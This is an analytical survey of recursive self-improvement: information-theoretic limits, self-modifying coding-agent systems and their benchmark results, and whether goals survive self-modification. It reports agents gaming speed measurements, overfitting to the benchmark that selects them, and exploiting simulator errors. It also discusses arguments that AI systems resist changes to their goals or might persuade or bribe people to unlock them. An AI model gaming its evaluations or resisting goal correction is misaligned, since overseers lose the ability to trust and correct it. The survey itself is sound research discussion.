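The depth of an object x is the running time of the fastest program that prints it, counting only programs at most s bits longer than the shortest. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow, because the shortest program more or less contains them and just copies them out. A complete table of best moves in chess has a short description but is presumably very deep, since nobody knows a short program that produces it without an enormous search.

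Bennett proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. Depth therefore takes time to build up, and a closed system can keep adding to it as long as it can keep computing. But depth is not the same as value, since the result of a pointless calculation may also take a long time to compute.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar correction for observers with limited computing power. Such an observer looks for the program that runs within a time limit and gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program's length and the bits needed to fill in what it fails to predict. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, which measures how much structure this observer can learn from the data. Coin flips have almost none because the observer can only record them.

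Computation can create information for an observer with limited computing time, although standard information theory implies that a fixed calculation never creates any. Such an observer may find many useful patterns in a record of expert chess games, even though an observer with unlimited time could work out everything in the record from the rules and a few facts about the players. All real observers are limited in this way, including the system itself.

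Yudkowsky accepts that the complexity argument contains a real limit. No closed system can determine which programs of a given size halt once that size exceeds the system's own complexity by more than a small constant. This is an upper bound, and he expects real systems to fail long before they reach it. He argues that observing the world would hardly help, because a system with enough memory could imagine every possible observation and its own reaction to it. An outside source could supply the answers only if it happened to be right and the system happened to trust it. His examples assume enormous time and memory, and he concedes that a mind confined to a laptop might be much more limited.

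### A proof checker in a sealed room

Zenil defines a training signal as external if its correctness does not depend on the model's current output distribution. He includes fresh data, environment feedback, simulation results, and any output that an external verifier has approved.

The wins and losses of the stick-game program qualify as an external signal, because the rules determine who won regardless of the program's own evaluation. But the rules were inside the program from the start, so nothing has to enter the system for the signal to continue. Likewise, a sealed computer that contains a proof checker is a closed system with a permanent external signal. Zenil's theorems therefore do not apply to it. The logarithmic bounds do apply, but they do not prevent it from proving new theorems.

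Zenil argues that forecasts of a technological singularity concern increasingly autonomous systems, and that autonomy makes the share of external signal vanish. This argument equates independence from people with independence from everything else. An AI that ran its own laboratory might need no human help and still receive measurements, and an AI that wrote software could run the tests itself.

He replies that self-improvement through a game engine or a compiler depends on a perfect verifier, and that no such verifier exists for open-ended subjects such as language or physical reality. A learned verifier can degrade along with the system it judges, and if the verifier is a crude fixed rule, the system will learn to exploit it. He concludes that the impossibility results hold wherever the truth is not encoded in a formal environment that a computer can run.

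The warnings are reasonable, but his theorems don't fully support the conclusion. Under his own definition, a thermometer reading is an external signal, even though the weather is not a formal environment. His theorems also don't require a perfect signal. In the resampling game, the fresh sentences keep diversity up whether or not they are well written. An imperfect verifier can mislead a system into pursuing the wrong target, but that is a different problem from having no target.

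In line with this reading, Chen and colleagues find that self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where it cannot. They rank evaluators from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's unaided judgement of itself, and report that stronger evaluators go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement.

### The mathematics of 2026

Besides his theorems, Zenil argues on philosophical grounds that current generative AI cannot produce synthetic knowledge, meaning new concepts, laws or truths that do not simply derive from its input. He borrows the term from Immanuel Kant's distinction between analytic and synthetic judgements, and calls these systems analytic engines that recombine patterns from their training data.

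The claim fits badly with the mathematics that AI systems helped produce in 2026. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

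In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a remark that Alpöge guided the approach, though "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore weak evidence about what an AI can do alone. AI systems also settled other open problems that month. On the third day of a run, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a longstanding problem about the power of quantum computers. The Quantum Insider described the work in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

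In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song on finding the links of smallest total weight that connect a network. Their method uses no randomness and takes time proportional to the size of the network, which solved a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that an AI model had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying those ideas.

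Every proof follows from axioms, including the proofs people find. If these results derive from the input because the models had seen the axioms, as a defender of Zenil might argue, then no mathematician has produced synthetic knowledge either, although Kant classed mathematical judgements as synthetic. If "derive from the input" instead means recombining familiar patterns, then recombination was enough to settle a question mathematicians had been unable to answer for more than 150 years, and the limit is much less restrictive than Zenil suggests.

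A better defence is that a language model working with a proof checker is the kind of combination Zenil recommends. He wants to join statistical learning to symbolic methods, particularly a search for short programs that explain the data. For example, a learner that sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and finds the program "print even numbers" also recovers the numbers missing from its sample. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits that advice, but a checker only accepts or rejects a proof, so the ideas had to come from the model and the mathematician guiding it.

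Zenil's own solution again raises the question of what counts as external information. He counts a built-in preference for short programs as external, and says it can keep a system aligned with reality even as the share of external data falls to zero, provided that reality is simple enough. A programmer can install such a preference before the system starts, as with a proof checker. If it counts as external, a fully closed system can have all the external information it needs for this purpose.

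A proof of the Riemann hypothesis also shows how little the complexity bounds measure. A short program could go through all possible Lean files in order of length and stop at the first one that proves the hypothesis. It would need only Lean's checker, the statement of the hypothesis and a few lines of search code. The proof it printed could not be more complex than the program, so a system that already had the checker and the question would gain almost no bits by finding the answer. Yet the search would almost certainly take far longer than the age of the universe. The proof would have a short description but, as far as anyone knows, great logical depth.

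Hegelich and colleagues anticipate part of this argument. They point out that a short program can list every possible history without selecting any of them, and that specifying one history may take as many bits as the history contains. This is true of an arbitrary history, but a proof search can select its result with a short criterion, such as "the first valid proof of this statement". Someone, or the system itself, must still choose which statements are worth proving. The system could use a simple rule, such as preferring short statements that have resisted many attempts, but no known rule reliably picks out the important ones.

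None of these AI systems was closed. They had learned from a vast amount of human mathematics, and people chose at least some of the problems. The results refute the claim that current generative AI cannot produce new knowledge, but they do not show that a closed system would keep producing it forever. They are also results in mathematics, where truths follow from axioms. A new law of physics would need evidence that nobody can derive from axioms.

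### Schaul's three conditions

Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind set out what a closed system would need in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). An agent inside the system learns, while an observer outside judges its performance but sends nothing in. Schaul argues that the agent can master any desired ability if three conditions hold:

1. It receives feedback that is informative enough and aligned with what the observer wants.
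2. Its experience covers a broad enough range of situations.
3. It has enough capacity and resources, such as memory and computing power.

The stick-game program meets all three conditions. The rules decide every game correctly, the program can consider every size of pile up to some limit, and the calculation is easy. If the program memorised the best move for each pile and had practised only with piles of up to 20 sticks, it would have no stored move for a pile of 21, so it would fail the second condition.

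Schaul sets aside the third condition and concentrates on the other two. He focuses mainly on agents that take in and produce language, so that their output can become their next input, and he calls this Socratic learning. He argues that it can improve performance far beyond what the initial data contains, limited only by time and by the risk that the feedback gradually drifts from what the observer wants.

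For mathematics, a proof checker meets only part of the first condition. Its verdicts on which proofs are valid match the observer's, but it does not assess whether a theorem matters. A system that earned a point for each new theorem could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 1 = 3 and so on forever. This would satisfy Sigaud and colleagues' requirement of endless newness for an undemanding observer, but a mathematician would soon lose interest.

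Schaul proposes replacing a single universal score with many language games, each with its own rules for interaction and for scoring the players. A debate could be one game and a negotiation another. A narrow game is easier to score reliably than intelligence in general, and a large variety of games would help with coverage. The system would also have to decide which games to play and which new ones to invent. Those decisions need feedback too, so the difficulty of judging what is worthwhile returns when the system chooses games.

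For questions about the world, the second condition is harder to meet, because experience from inside a closed system covers only what its starting data and simulators contain. A closed system could design millions of drugs and test them in a simulator of the human body. If the simulator left out some toxic effect, no amount of further testing inside the system would reveal it. The system might even favour toxic drugs, because a search for the highest score tends to find the simulator's errors.

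## What self-modifying AI systems have achieved

Several research groups have built AI systems that rewrite their own code. None of these systems is closed, because each runs on a language model trained on human writing, and most also receive results from tests that people wrote. The systems usually change their harness rather than the model itself. The harness is everything around the model that turns it into an agent, including its instructions, tools, memory and control code.

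### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine waits for a proof before it changes itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with a single coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The choice favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
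2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The fourth step sets a minimum standard for reproduction, which is the first of Soros and Stanley's conditions for open-ended evolution. Their second condition, that new kinds of individual create new ways of meeting the standard, does not hold because the tasks never change.

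After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a set of reported problems in real software projects. The first agent had solved 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a multi-language programming benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench figures are now mostly of historical interest. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. But comparisons between systems that use the same model and tasks are still informative.

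Zhang and colleagues made two such comparisons. In one, the original agent wrote every change, so improved agents never helped produce later ones. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the other, the system kept only its latest working version instead of an archive, and one bad change made later progress harder. The full system outscored both versions on both benchmarks. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent had scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

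The first comparison is evidence of recursive self-improvement in Yampolskiy's sense, because improved agents were better at producing further improvements. The improvements were ordinary engineering changes that let later agents view part of a file instead of all of it, attempt a task several times, and use a model to choose the best attempt.

These features also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the run, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%. The newer model did no better than the older one in the original agent, which Zhang and colleagues had deliberately kept simple. Some of the gain therefore probably came from adding tools that human engineers already knew were useful. The best agent roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent but did not match the best closed-source ones.

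### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents partly by their own scores, although what matters about a parent is how good its descendants will be. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to this. They borrow the word "clade" from biology for an agent together with all its descendants, and define the agent's clade-metaproductivity as

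$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T},a) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}_B \sim p_\pi(\cdot\mid\mathcal{T},a)}\Big[\max_{a' \in C(\mathcal{T}_B,\,a)} U(a')\Big]$$

𝒯 is the family tree of all the agents so far, and a is the agent that the system modifies next. The policy π decides which agents to modify and test until the budget runs out, which leaves the final tree 𝒯_B. C(𝒯_B, a) is the clade of a in that tree, and U is an agent's success rate on the tasks. In words, CMP is the score one should expect from the best member of a's clade at the end of the search. (This version assumes that the system can tell which member is best.)

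Choosing successors by CMP lets a system accept a lower score now for a higher one later. Wang and colleagues prove that a system able to look up exact CMP values could reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions, assuming that only the final agent's score counts, tests are repeatable, proofs use none of the budget, and each modification uses one unit of it. These assumptions remove much of the original difficulty, because Schmidhuber's machine runs only once and loses reward while it searches for proofs.

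CMP depends on more than an agent's ability to improve. An agent belongs to its own clade, so one with a high score has a high CMP even if all its descendants are worse. CMP also depends on the remaining budget, since an agent that needs ten modifications to produce something good is of little use when only five are left. Finally, U must stay the same, so CMP is not a fair measure of a successor with a different goal.

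The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates an agent's CMP as the share of its clade's tests that were passed. Suppose agents A and B each have two children, and every agent takes ten tests. A passes six and its children pass four and two, for a total of 12 out of 30. B passes only four, but its children pass seven each, for a total of 18. The system will therefore tend to prefer B as a parent, even though A itself scored higher. Because the estimate is an average and CMP is a maximum, the estimate can be low for a clade with one excellent agent and many weak ones. To reduce this problem, the system gives more tests to agents that have done well, which increases their weight in the average.

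Wang and colleagues compared the estimates with the best scores that descendants reached on 60 SWE-bench tasks. When estimates based on more tests were given more weight, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.29 for the measure that guides the Darwin Gödel Machine. Without the weighting, the gap was much smaller, at 0.51 compared with 0.41.

Both systems then started from the same agent and made 800 task attempts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 tasks and the other system's best solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The saving in computing time was more convincing, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the other system used 1,231. After a longer run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent also solved 40.1% of 207 tasks from a related benchmark that was not used to develop it. A leading human-designed agent with the same model solved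 39.6%, one task fewer.

### Systems that change how they improve

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people turns test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) makes that procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. Being able to edit the procedure matters most outside programming. An agent that gets better at programming should also get better at reprogramming itself, but one that gets better at writing poetry may not.

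The team ran each version of the system five times on two tasks: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The table gives median scores on test tasks the systems had not seen.

| | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
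| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |

The advantages over the last two versions were statistically significant, but the advantage over the hand-adapted system was not. The starting agent scored zero on papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the correct format.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the ability to improve separately from the ability to do the tasks. They gave hyperagents from the earlier runs a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The meta agent could produce up to 50 new task agents but could not change itself. The median gain was 0 with the original meta agent, 0.63 with the whole transferred hyperagent, 0.62 with only its meta agent, and 0.10 with only its task agent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing.

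This is good evidence that the meta agents had learned something general about making improvements. They had added records of how each version scored and a memory for explanations and plans. According to one stored note, the latest version accepted 94% of papers because of an over-correction and needed a stricter approach.

But the score on the mathematics task also started at zero because the answers were badly formatted, and the experiment does not separate fixing the format from learning to grade. The advantage of transferred hyperagents shrank when the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, systems that started with transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and systems that started from scratch reached 0.61, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

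*Organon* (2026) describes agents that revise their own search procedure during a run, with a median of 11 revisions. On one geometry problem, the best result did not improve for 35 attempts, until the agent changed how it allocated computing time. The timing suggests that the change helped, but the search might have found a better result anyway.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent for AI research tasks such as training models and designing algorithms. In eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's average score on hidden data rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. It also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four other benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was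 unlike any of the tasks used to select rewrites.

The improved agent also cheated less. When asked to speed up small programs, it gamed the speed measurement in 32% of cases, down from 55% before it was improved. The engineers' agent did so in 39% of cases, but there were only 38 cases, so the two agents differed by just three. Nobody asked for the reduction in cheating, though choosing agents by their results on hidden data may well have favoured honest solutions.

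Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive, but the engineers' agent wrote all 99 proposals, not the agent being improved. To test whether an improved agent could drive further improvement, the team had one do the rewriting and compared it with the engineers' agent, in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the engineers' agent, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to be conclusive.

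### Adapting to the test

A system that selects agents by their test scores may produce agents that are good at little besides the test. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, found signs of this when they reran both Gödel-machine successors with a newer model on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They compared the two systems with their own, ELITE, which never runs its candidates on tasks. ELITE writes seven different changes to the same parent, reads the resulting code and combines the changes that fit together.

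| Average success rate (%) | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

The two older systems gained more than 26 points on the benchmark that guided them and almost nothing on the others. The contrast was weaker with a second model, because both systems gained six points on SWE-bench Verified. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements had transferred well between benchmarks in 2025, perhaps because its first agent was then so weak that almost any sensible tool helped on all of them.

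ELITE still depends on a form of evaluation. The model judges the code by reading it, and automatic checks confirm that each new agent runs. Without those checks, the final score on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4%, slightly below the starting score.

In one run of ELITE, most of the progress came from the first accepted change, which raised the score from 60% to 81.7%. The next four added five points in total. Six of the seven candidates in that first step scored at least 76.7% on their own, which suggests that the starting agent had weaknesses that were easy to fix. Progress was more even when ELITE started from a better-established agent running Claude Opus 5.5, whose score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% over six accepted changes.

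Random variation can also be mistaken for progress. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports that one loop accepted three edits that had never run, because of a bug. Fixing the bug changed the score from 0.396 to 0.375, which was within the noise.

### Letting the evaluator change

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to the evaluator by developing coding agents together with the AI reviewers that grade their work. The reviewer stays the same for a set period, after which a new reviewer can replace it if the new one agrees better with a fixed collection of correct verdicts, such as which code changes people accepted. After a replacement, the system erases the old reviewer's grades because they are not comparable with the new ones.

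The fixed collection limits how far the standard can drift. If every reviewer's measured agreement is within 2 percentage points of its true value, a replacement can be at most 4 points worse than the reviewer before it. The system falls between the two kinds of self-improvement that Chen and colleagues distinguish, because its evaluator changes but is still checked against the fixed external collection.

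On DeepSWE, a recent coding benchmark, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a similar search with a fixed evaluator. The two searches did about equally well at first, but the one with the fixed evaluator stopped finding better agents while the other continued. This supports the idea that a changing standard can help a search keep finding better agents, at least for a while.

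The results are harder to interpret where no objective test exists. The share of AI-written research papers that reviewers accepted rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but all four reviewers were AI systems, and the same search produced one of them. The strictest reviewer accepted only 5%.

### Training without supervision

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that changes a model's weights. The system post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model, meaning it trained the model further after its initial training, for a public logical reasoning competition. People prepared the starting code and data, and the system then ran four rounds alone.

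Each round used eight AI workers. One repeated the baseline to show how much results varied by chance, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or training method. Another agent then read a summary of the results and rewrote the search policy for the next round.

| Round | Internal score | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human-written baseline) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
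| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The top human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026.

In round 3, workers raised the internal score sharply by concentrating on equation problems, where the model looked weakest, but the competition score hardly moved. Another worker gave equation problems less weight, which lowered the internal score on them without hurting the competition score. The policy for round 4 was therefore to accept a lower internal score if the competition score might rise.

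Shi and colleagues regard this as discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. That is partly fair, since nobody told it which problems were misleading or what to do about them. However, its permanent instructions already identified the competition score as authoritative and the gap between the two scores as worth watching. It also could not have detected anything wrong without the competition score. A closed system with only the internal score would have rated round 3 as its greatest success.

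The 0.86 score also calls for caution because the competition score guided the search, so it is not a result on untouched data, and the team ran the campaign only once. Every round restarted from the same code and model, with only the search policy and a log of findings carried over, so the system did not build a chain of successors. Shi and colleagues also ran the loop on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results for comparison. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a related design in which the tools for diagnosing training problems develop along with the model.

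### The systems against the definitions

The table compares the main systems against the properties that the rival definitions require. "Language" in the table has the broad meaning that Hegelich and colleagues give it.

| System | Changes its rules? | Changes its language? | Changes its evaluator? | Changes its goals? | Novel and learnable to people? | Does improvement persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
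| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's code, but not the archive or choice of parents | New tools, same model | No | No | Not measured | Through 80 rounds; longer runs not tested |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Agent's code, but not the search | New tools, same model | No | No | Not measured | A variant levelled off on DeepSWE |
| Hyperagents | Agent's code and the procedure for changing it | New tools and memory, same model | No | No | Not measured | Up to 200 rounds; acceleration not shown |
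| AIDE² | Agent's code, but not the agent that rewrites it | New search and memory methods, same model | No | No | Not measured | Last accepted change at step 85 of 100 |
| ELITE | Agent's code, but not the method of combining changes | New tools, same model | No | No | Not measured | Mostly in the first step in one run |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Code of agents and reviewers | New tools, same model | Yes, with a fixed anchor | No | Not measured | Outlasted a search with a fixed evaluator |
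| A-Evolve-Training | Search policy and training recipes | Trained model's weights change; concepts not measured | Relies less on the internal score | No | Not measured | Smaller gains in the last two rounds |

Whether new tools extend a system's language depends on the definition. The original agents could already write any program, so a better editing tool does not let them express anything new. The tool might still meet Cao and Yang's definition, under which an addition must make tasks solvable within a budget. They would test this by removing the addition. Such a check is worthwhile, since Srikanth and colleagues replayed one selection rule that AIDE² had invented and found it had never affected a choice. Lu applies the closure theorem to the Darwin Gödel Machine, assuming that its language model and benchmark are fixed resources. Under that assumption, the system cannot leave its layer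 by rewriting itself.

Researchers could measure novelty and learnability with the records they already keep. They could show programmers the first 20 versions of an agent, then the first 40, and ask them each time to predict what later versions will do. Srikanth and colleagues find their improved agents hard to interpret, which could make them hard to learn from. A positive result would also be weak evidence of progress, since a random walk passes the same test.

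The last column is hard to interpret for a different reason. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves that if quality cannot exceed 1, the expected gains over an endless series of improvements add up to at most 1 minus the starting value. An agent that starts at 0.6 can gain at most 0.4, so its progress on that measure must level off even if it keeps developing in other ways. Levelling off well below the maximum is more informative. On DeepSWE, the search with the fixed evaluator stalled at an agent that solved 75% of the held-out tasks, although the other search showed that the same model could solve at least 82%.

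## Do goals survive when a system remakes itself?

None of the self-modifying systems compared above replaced the goals that people gave it. Researchers disagree about what a more capable system would do if it could rewrite all of itself, including its goals. Some expect it to protect its goals through every rewrite. Goertzel and Weinbaum expect an open-ended intelligence to change its goals as it develops.

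### Why a system might protect its goals

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions, and so their goals, from modification. His web page *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

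Suppose a robot whose goal is to play chess expects to play 1,000 more games, and a change to its goal would make it play checkers in half of them. After the change, the robot would be as satisfied with the mixture as it is now with chess. But it has to decide before the change, using its present goal, and by that goal 1,000 games of chess are better than 500. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, and doesn't require the robot to fear change or value its own survival.

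Omohundro allows that a system might sometimes change its goals. A very poor system might accept payment to adopt a marketer's goals, and one defeated in war might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones to avoid being destroyed. In both cases, the system judges the change by its existing goals.

The argument assumes a system that has a definite goal and uses it to compare possible futures. It doesn't show that a learning system will come to work this way, or that such a system will succeed in protecting its goal. The Löbian obstacle, for instance, can prevent a system from proving that a successor will serve the same goal.

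A supporter can reply that even a system with shifting goals has a reason to freeze them, because its current goals are more likely to be achieved if later versions keep them. But every version has this same reason, so which goals last depends on which version is first able to freeze its own, and by then the goals may have changed many times.

### Why goals might change

In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel says that one can often tell in hindsight which goals an open-ended intelligence was pursuing, but usually cannot predict which goals it will pursue after it transcends itself. He treats goals as part of the system's organisation, so the thinking that changes the rest of the system can change them too.

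Goertzel gives himself as an example in *Goals That Grow Back*, a blog post from July 2026. At 18 he planned never to have children, because he thought they would distract him from research. He now has five children, a grandchild and a research career. Omohundro could answer that avoiding children was only a means to doing research, and that Goertzel dropped it when it proved unnecessary. It is often hard to tell from behaviour whether someone's final goals have changed or only their plans.

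A better argument for change is that a goal depends on the concepts that express it. Suppose a system has the goal of protecting all fish, and its concept of fish includes whales. When it learns that whales are mammals, it can stop protecting them or change the goal to "fish and whales". Each choice arguably preserves the original goal, and the goal itself doesn't determine which is right. A system that keeps rebuilding its concepts will face such choices repeatedly, even if it tries to keep its goals.

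### The paperclip dispute

The two views differ on the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to cover the universe with paperclips. Goertzel objects to the story's assumption that goals are separate from systems, so that any goal can go with any level of intelligence. He argues that no open-ended intelligence would pursue this goal, because achieving it would destroy the system's individuation, its existence as a distinct thing. He concedes that a paperclip maximiser may be possible, but would class it as a "rogue physical process", like an atom bomb, rather than a general intelligence.

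The obvious reply is that calling a dangerous system unintelligent does not make it less likely to arise. Atom bombs are dangerous without being intelligent, and a machine that could outplan everyone who tried to stop it would be just as dangerous under a definition of intelligence that excluded it.

The argument about individuation is also weaker than it looks, because the machine would destroy itself only at the very end, when it turned its own parts into paperclips. Until then it would have reason to keep itself intact and become more capable, since both would help it make more paperclips. A drive to survive and grow also would not make a system safe for others, because the system could do both at their expense. That is presumably why Goertzel adds a second goal of enabling the same development in all systems, but the first goal does not lead to the second.

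Goertzel's view would be reassuring if it were a prediction that the processes that make a system highly intelligent also tend to replace its crude goals. One could look for evidence for such a prediction, but his post offers none.

### Goals about goals

Goertzel has long worked on the danger of unwanted change. In a blog post, Goertzel (2008) tried to formalise "goal drift" under repeated self-modification, warning that the post contained no real proofs. In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) described an outer architecture that could go around many kinds of AI system, with a narrower AI component to estimate probabilities. He argued informally that the combination might preserve its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence.

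A decade later, Goertzel (2024) took a looser approach in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*. A metagoal is a goal about how a system manages its other goals. Goal stability means that the top-level goals stay nearly the same, while moderated goal evolution allows them to change, but only at a modest pace.

Goertzel prefers metagoals to locking a system's goals in unchangeable code. He expects an advanced system to adapt its other parts to get around the locked ones, or to persuade or bribe people to unlock them. He also doubts that a precise copy of human goals would be coherent, because those goals are ambiguous and keep changing. A second AI that guards the first would help only if its own motives were good.

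The metagoal for stability is that each change in the goals should be smaller than the last by some factor c, which is less than 1:

$$d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c \cdot d(G(t), G(t-N))$$

G(t) is the system's set of goals at time t, N is the time between comparisons, and d measures how different two sets of goals are. If c is 0.8 and the first change has size 1, the next must be smaller than 0.8, the one after that smaller than 0.64, and so on, so all the changes together add up to less than 5.

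Goertzel uses the contraction mapping theorem to argue that such a system settles down. If an update brings any two states closer together by at least some fixed factor, repeating it leads from every starting point to the same state, called a fixed point because the update leaves it unchanged.

Real rewrites also introduce errors, which the contraction condition used by Mikeda and Goertzel allows for. Let e be the distance between the system's goals and the fixed point. If each rewrite multiplies this distance by at most 0.8 and adds an error of at most 0.05, then

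$$e_{n+1} \le 0.8\,e_n + 0.05$$

With a factor of 0.8, a system that starts at the fixed point can be 0.05 away after one rewrite, 0.09 after two and 0.122 after three. The drift stays below 0.05/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25 no matter how many rewrites follow. If the factor is 1, nothing pulls the system back, so the drift can grow by 0.05 with each rewrite and reach 2.5 after 50.

### Settling down somewhere else

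A system can converge to a goal that is far from its original one. If the system in this example starts at a distance of 10 from the fixed point, after 20 rewrites it will be less than 0.4 from the fixed point and more than 9 from where it began. Under a true contraction, two systems with the same update rule would end up with nearly the same goals, even if one began with the goal of curing diseases and the other with the goal of making paperclips. To preserve a particular goal, people would have to make sure that it was the fixed point.

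Goertzel's metagoal does not guarantee a contraction. It compares successive goals of one system, whereas the theorem requires any two systems to move closer together. Suppose goals are points on a line, and two systems start at 0 and 20. Each first moves up by 1, and every later move is three-quarters the size of the one before. Both satisfy the metagoal with c = 0.8, but they approach 4 and 24 and stay 20 apart throughout. Goertzel does not justify moving from the first comparison to the second, though he does say his proofs are only rough sketches.

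In an earlier blog post, Goertzel had recognised that a system's goals could converge without preserving the original ones. He imagined a system whose goal includes replacing that goal with an improved version "in the spirit" of the old one. He thought that successive late versions might be almost identical, but found no reason to expect them to resemble the human goals the system started with. He compared the process to drawing a Koch snowflake by adding smaller and smaller triangles to the sides of a triangle. Successive drawings soon look the same, but the area they approach is 60% larger than that of the original triangle.

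*Metagoals* also lists ways the contraction could fail. The system might put too little effort into the metagoal, the surroundings might be too unpredictable, or the distance measure might ignore something important. Rare rewrites that greatly increase the drift can also outweigh the many that reduce it. If 99 rewrites in 100 multiply the drift by 0.8 and the other multiplies it by 30, the average drift grows by about 9% per rewrite. Nothing so far shows that real self-modifying systems satisfy the condition.

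For moderated goal evolution, Goertzel also proposes a limit, k, on how much goals can change in each interval. The system searches for rewrites that respect the limit, perhaps by simulating variants of itself. He appeals to Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that a continuous update on a suitably bounded space has a fixed point, but not that repeated updates will reach it. Here the fixed point is a probability distribution over the system's states. Goertzel says that once the system reaches it, small changes will never accumulate into large shifts.

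A system's goals could keep wandering even if each change were small and the system's statistics stayed perfectly stable. Suppose that at each step a clock's hour hand stays where it is, moves forward an hour or moves back an hour, with equal probability. Over time, all 12 hours become equally likely, and the probabilities stop changing. But the hand keeps moving, and it will eventually point to every hour.

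The simulations are also hard to reconcile with self-transcendence, in which a system becomes something its earlier self could not have predicted. A system that can predict its variants well enough to control their goals is not changing in that way. Goertzel argues that these metagoals would encourage a system to stay simple enough to understand itself, which may be good for safety but limits how far it can transcend itself.

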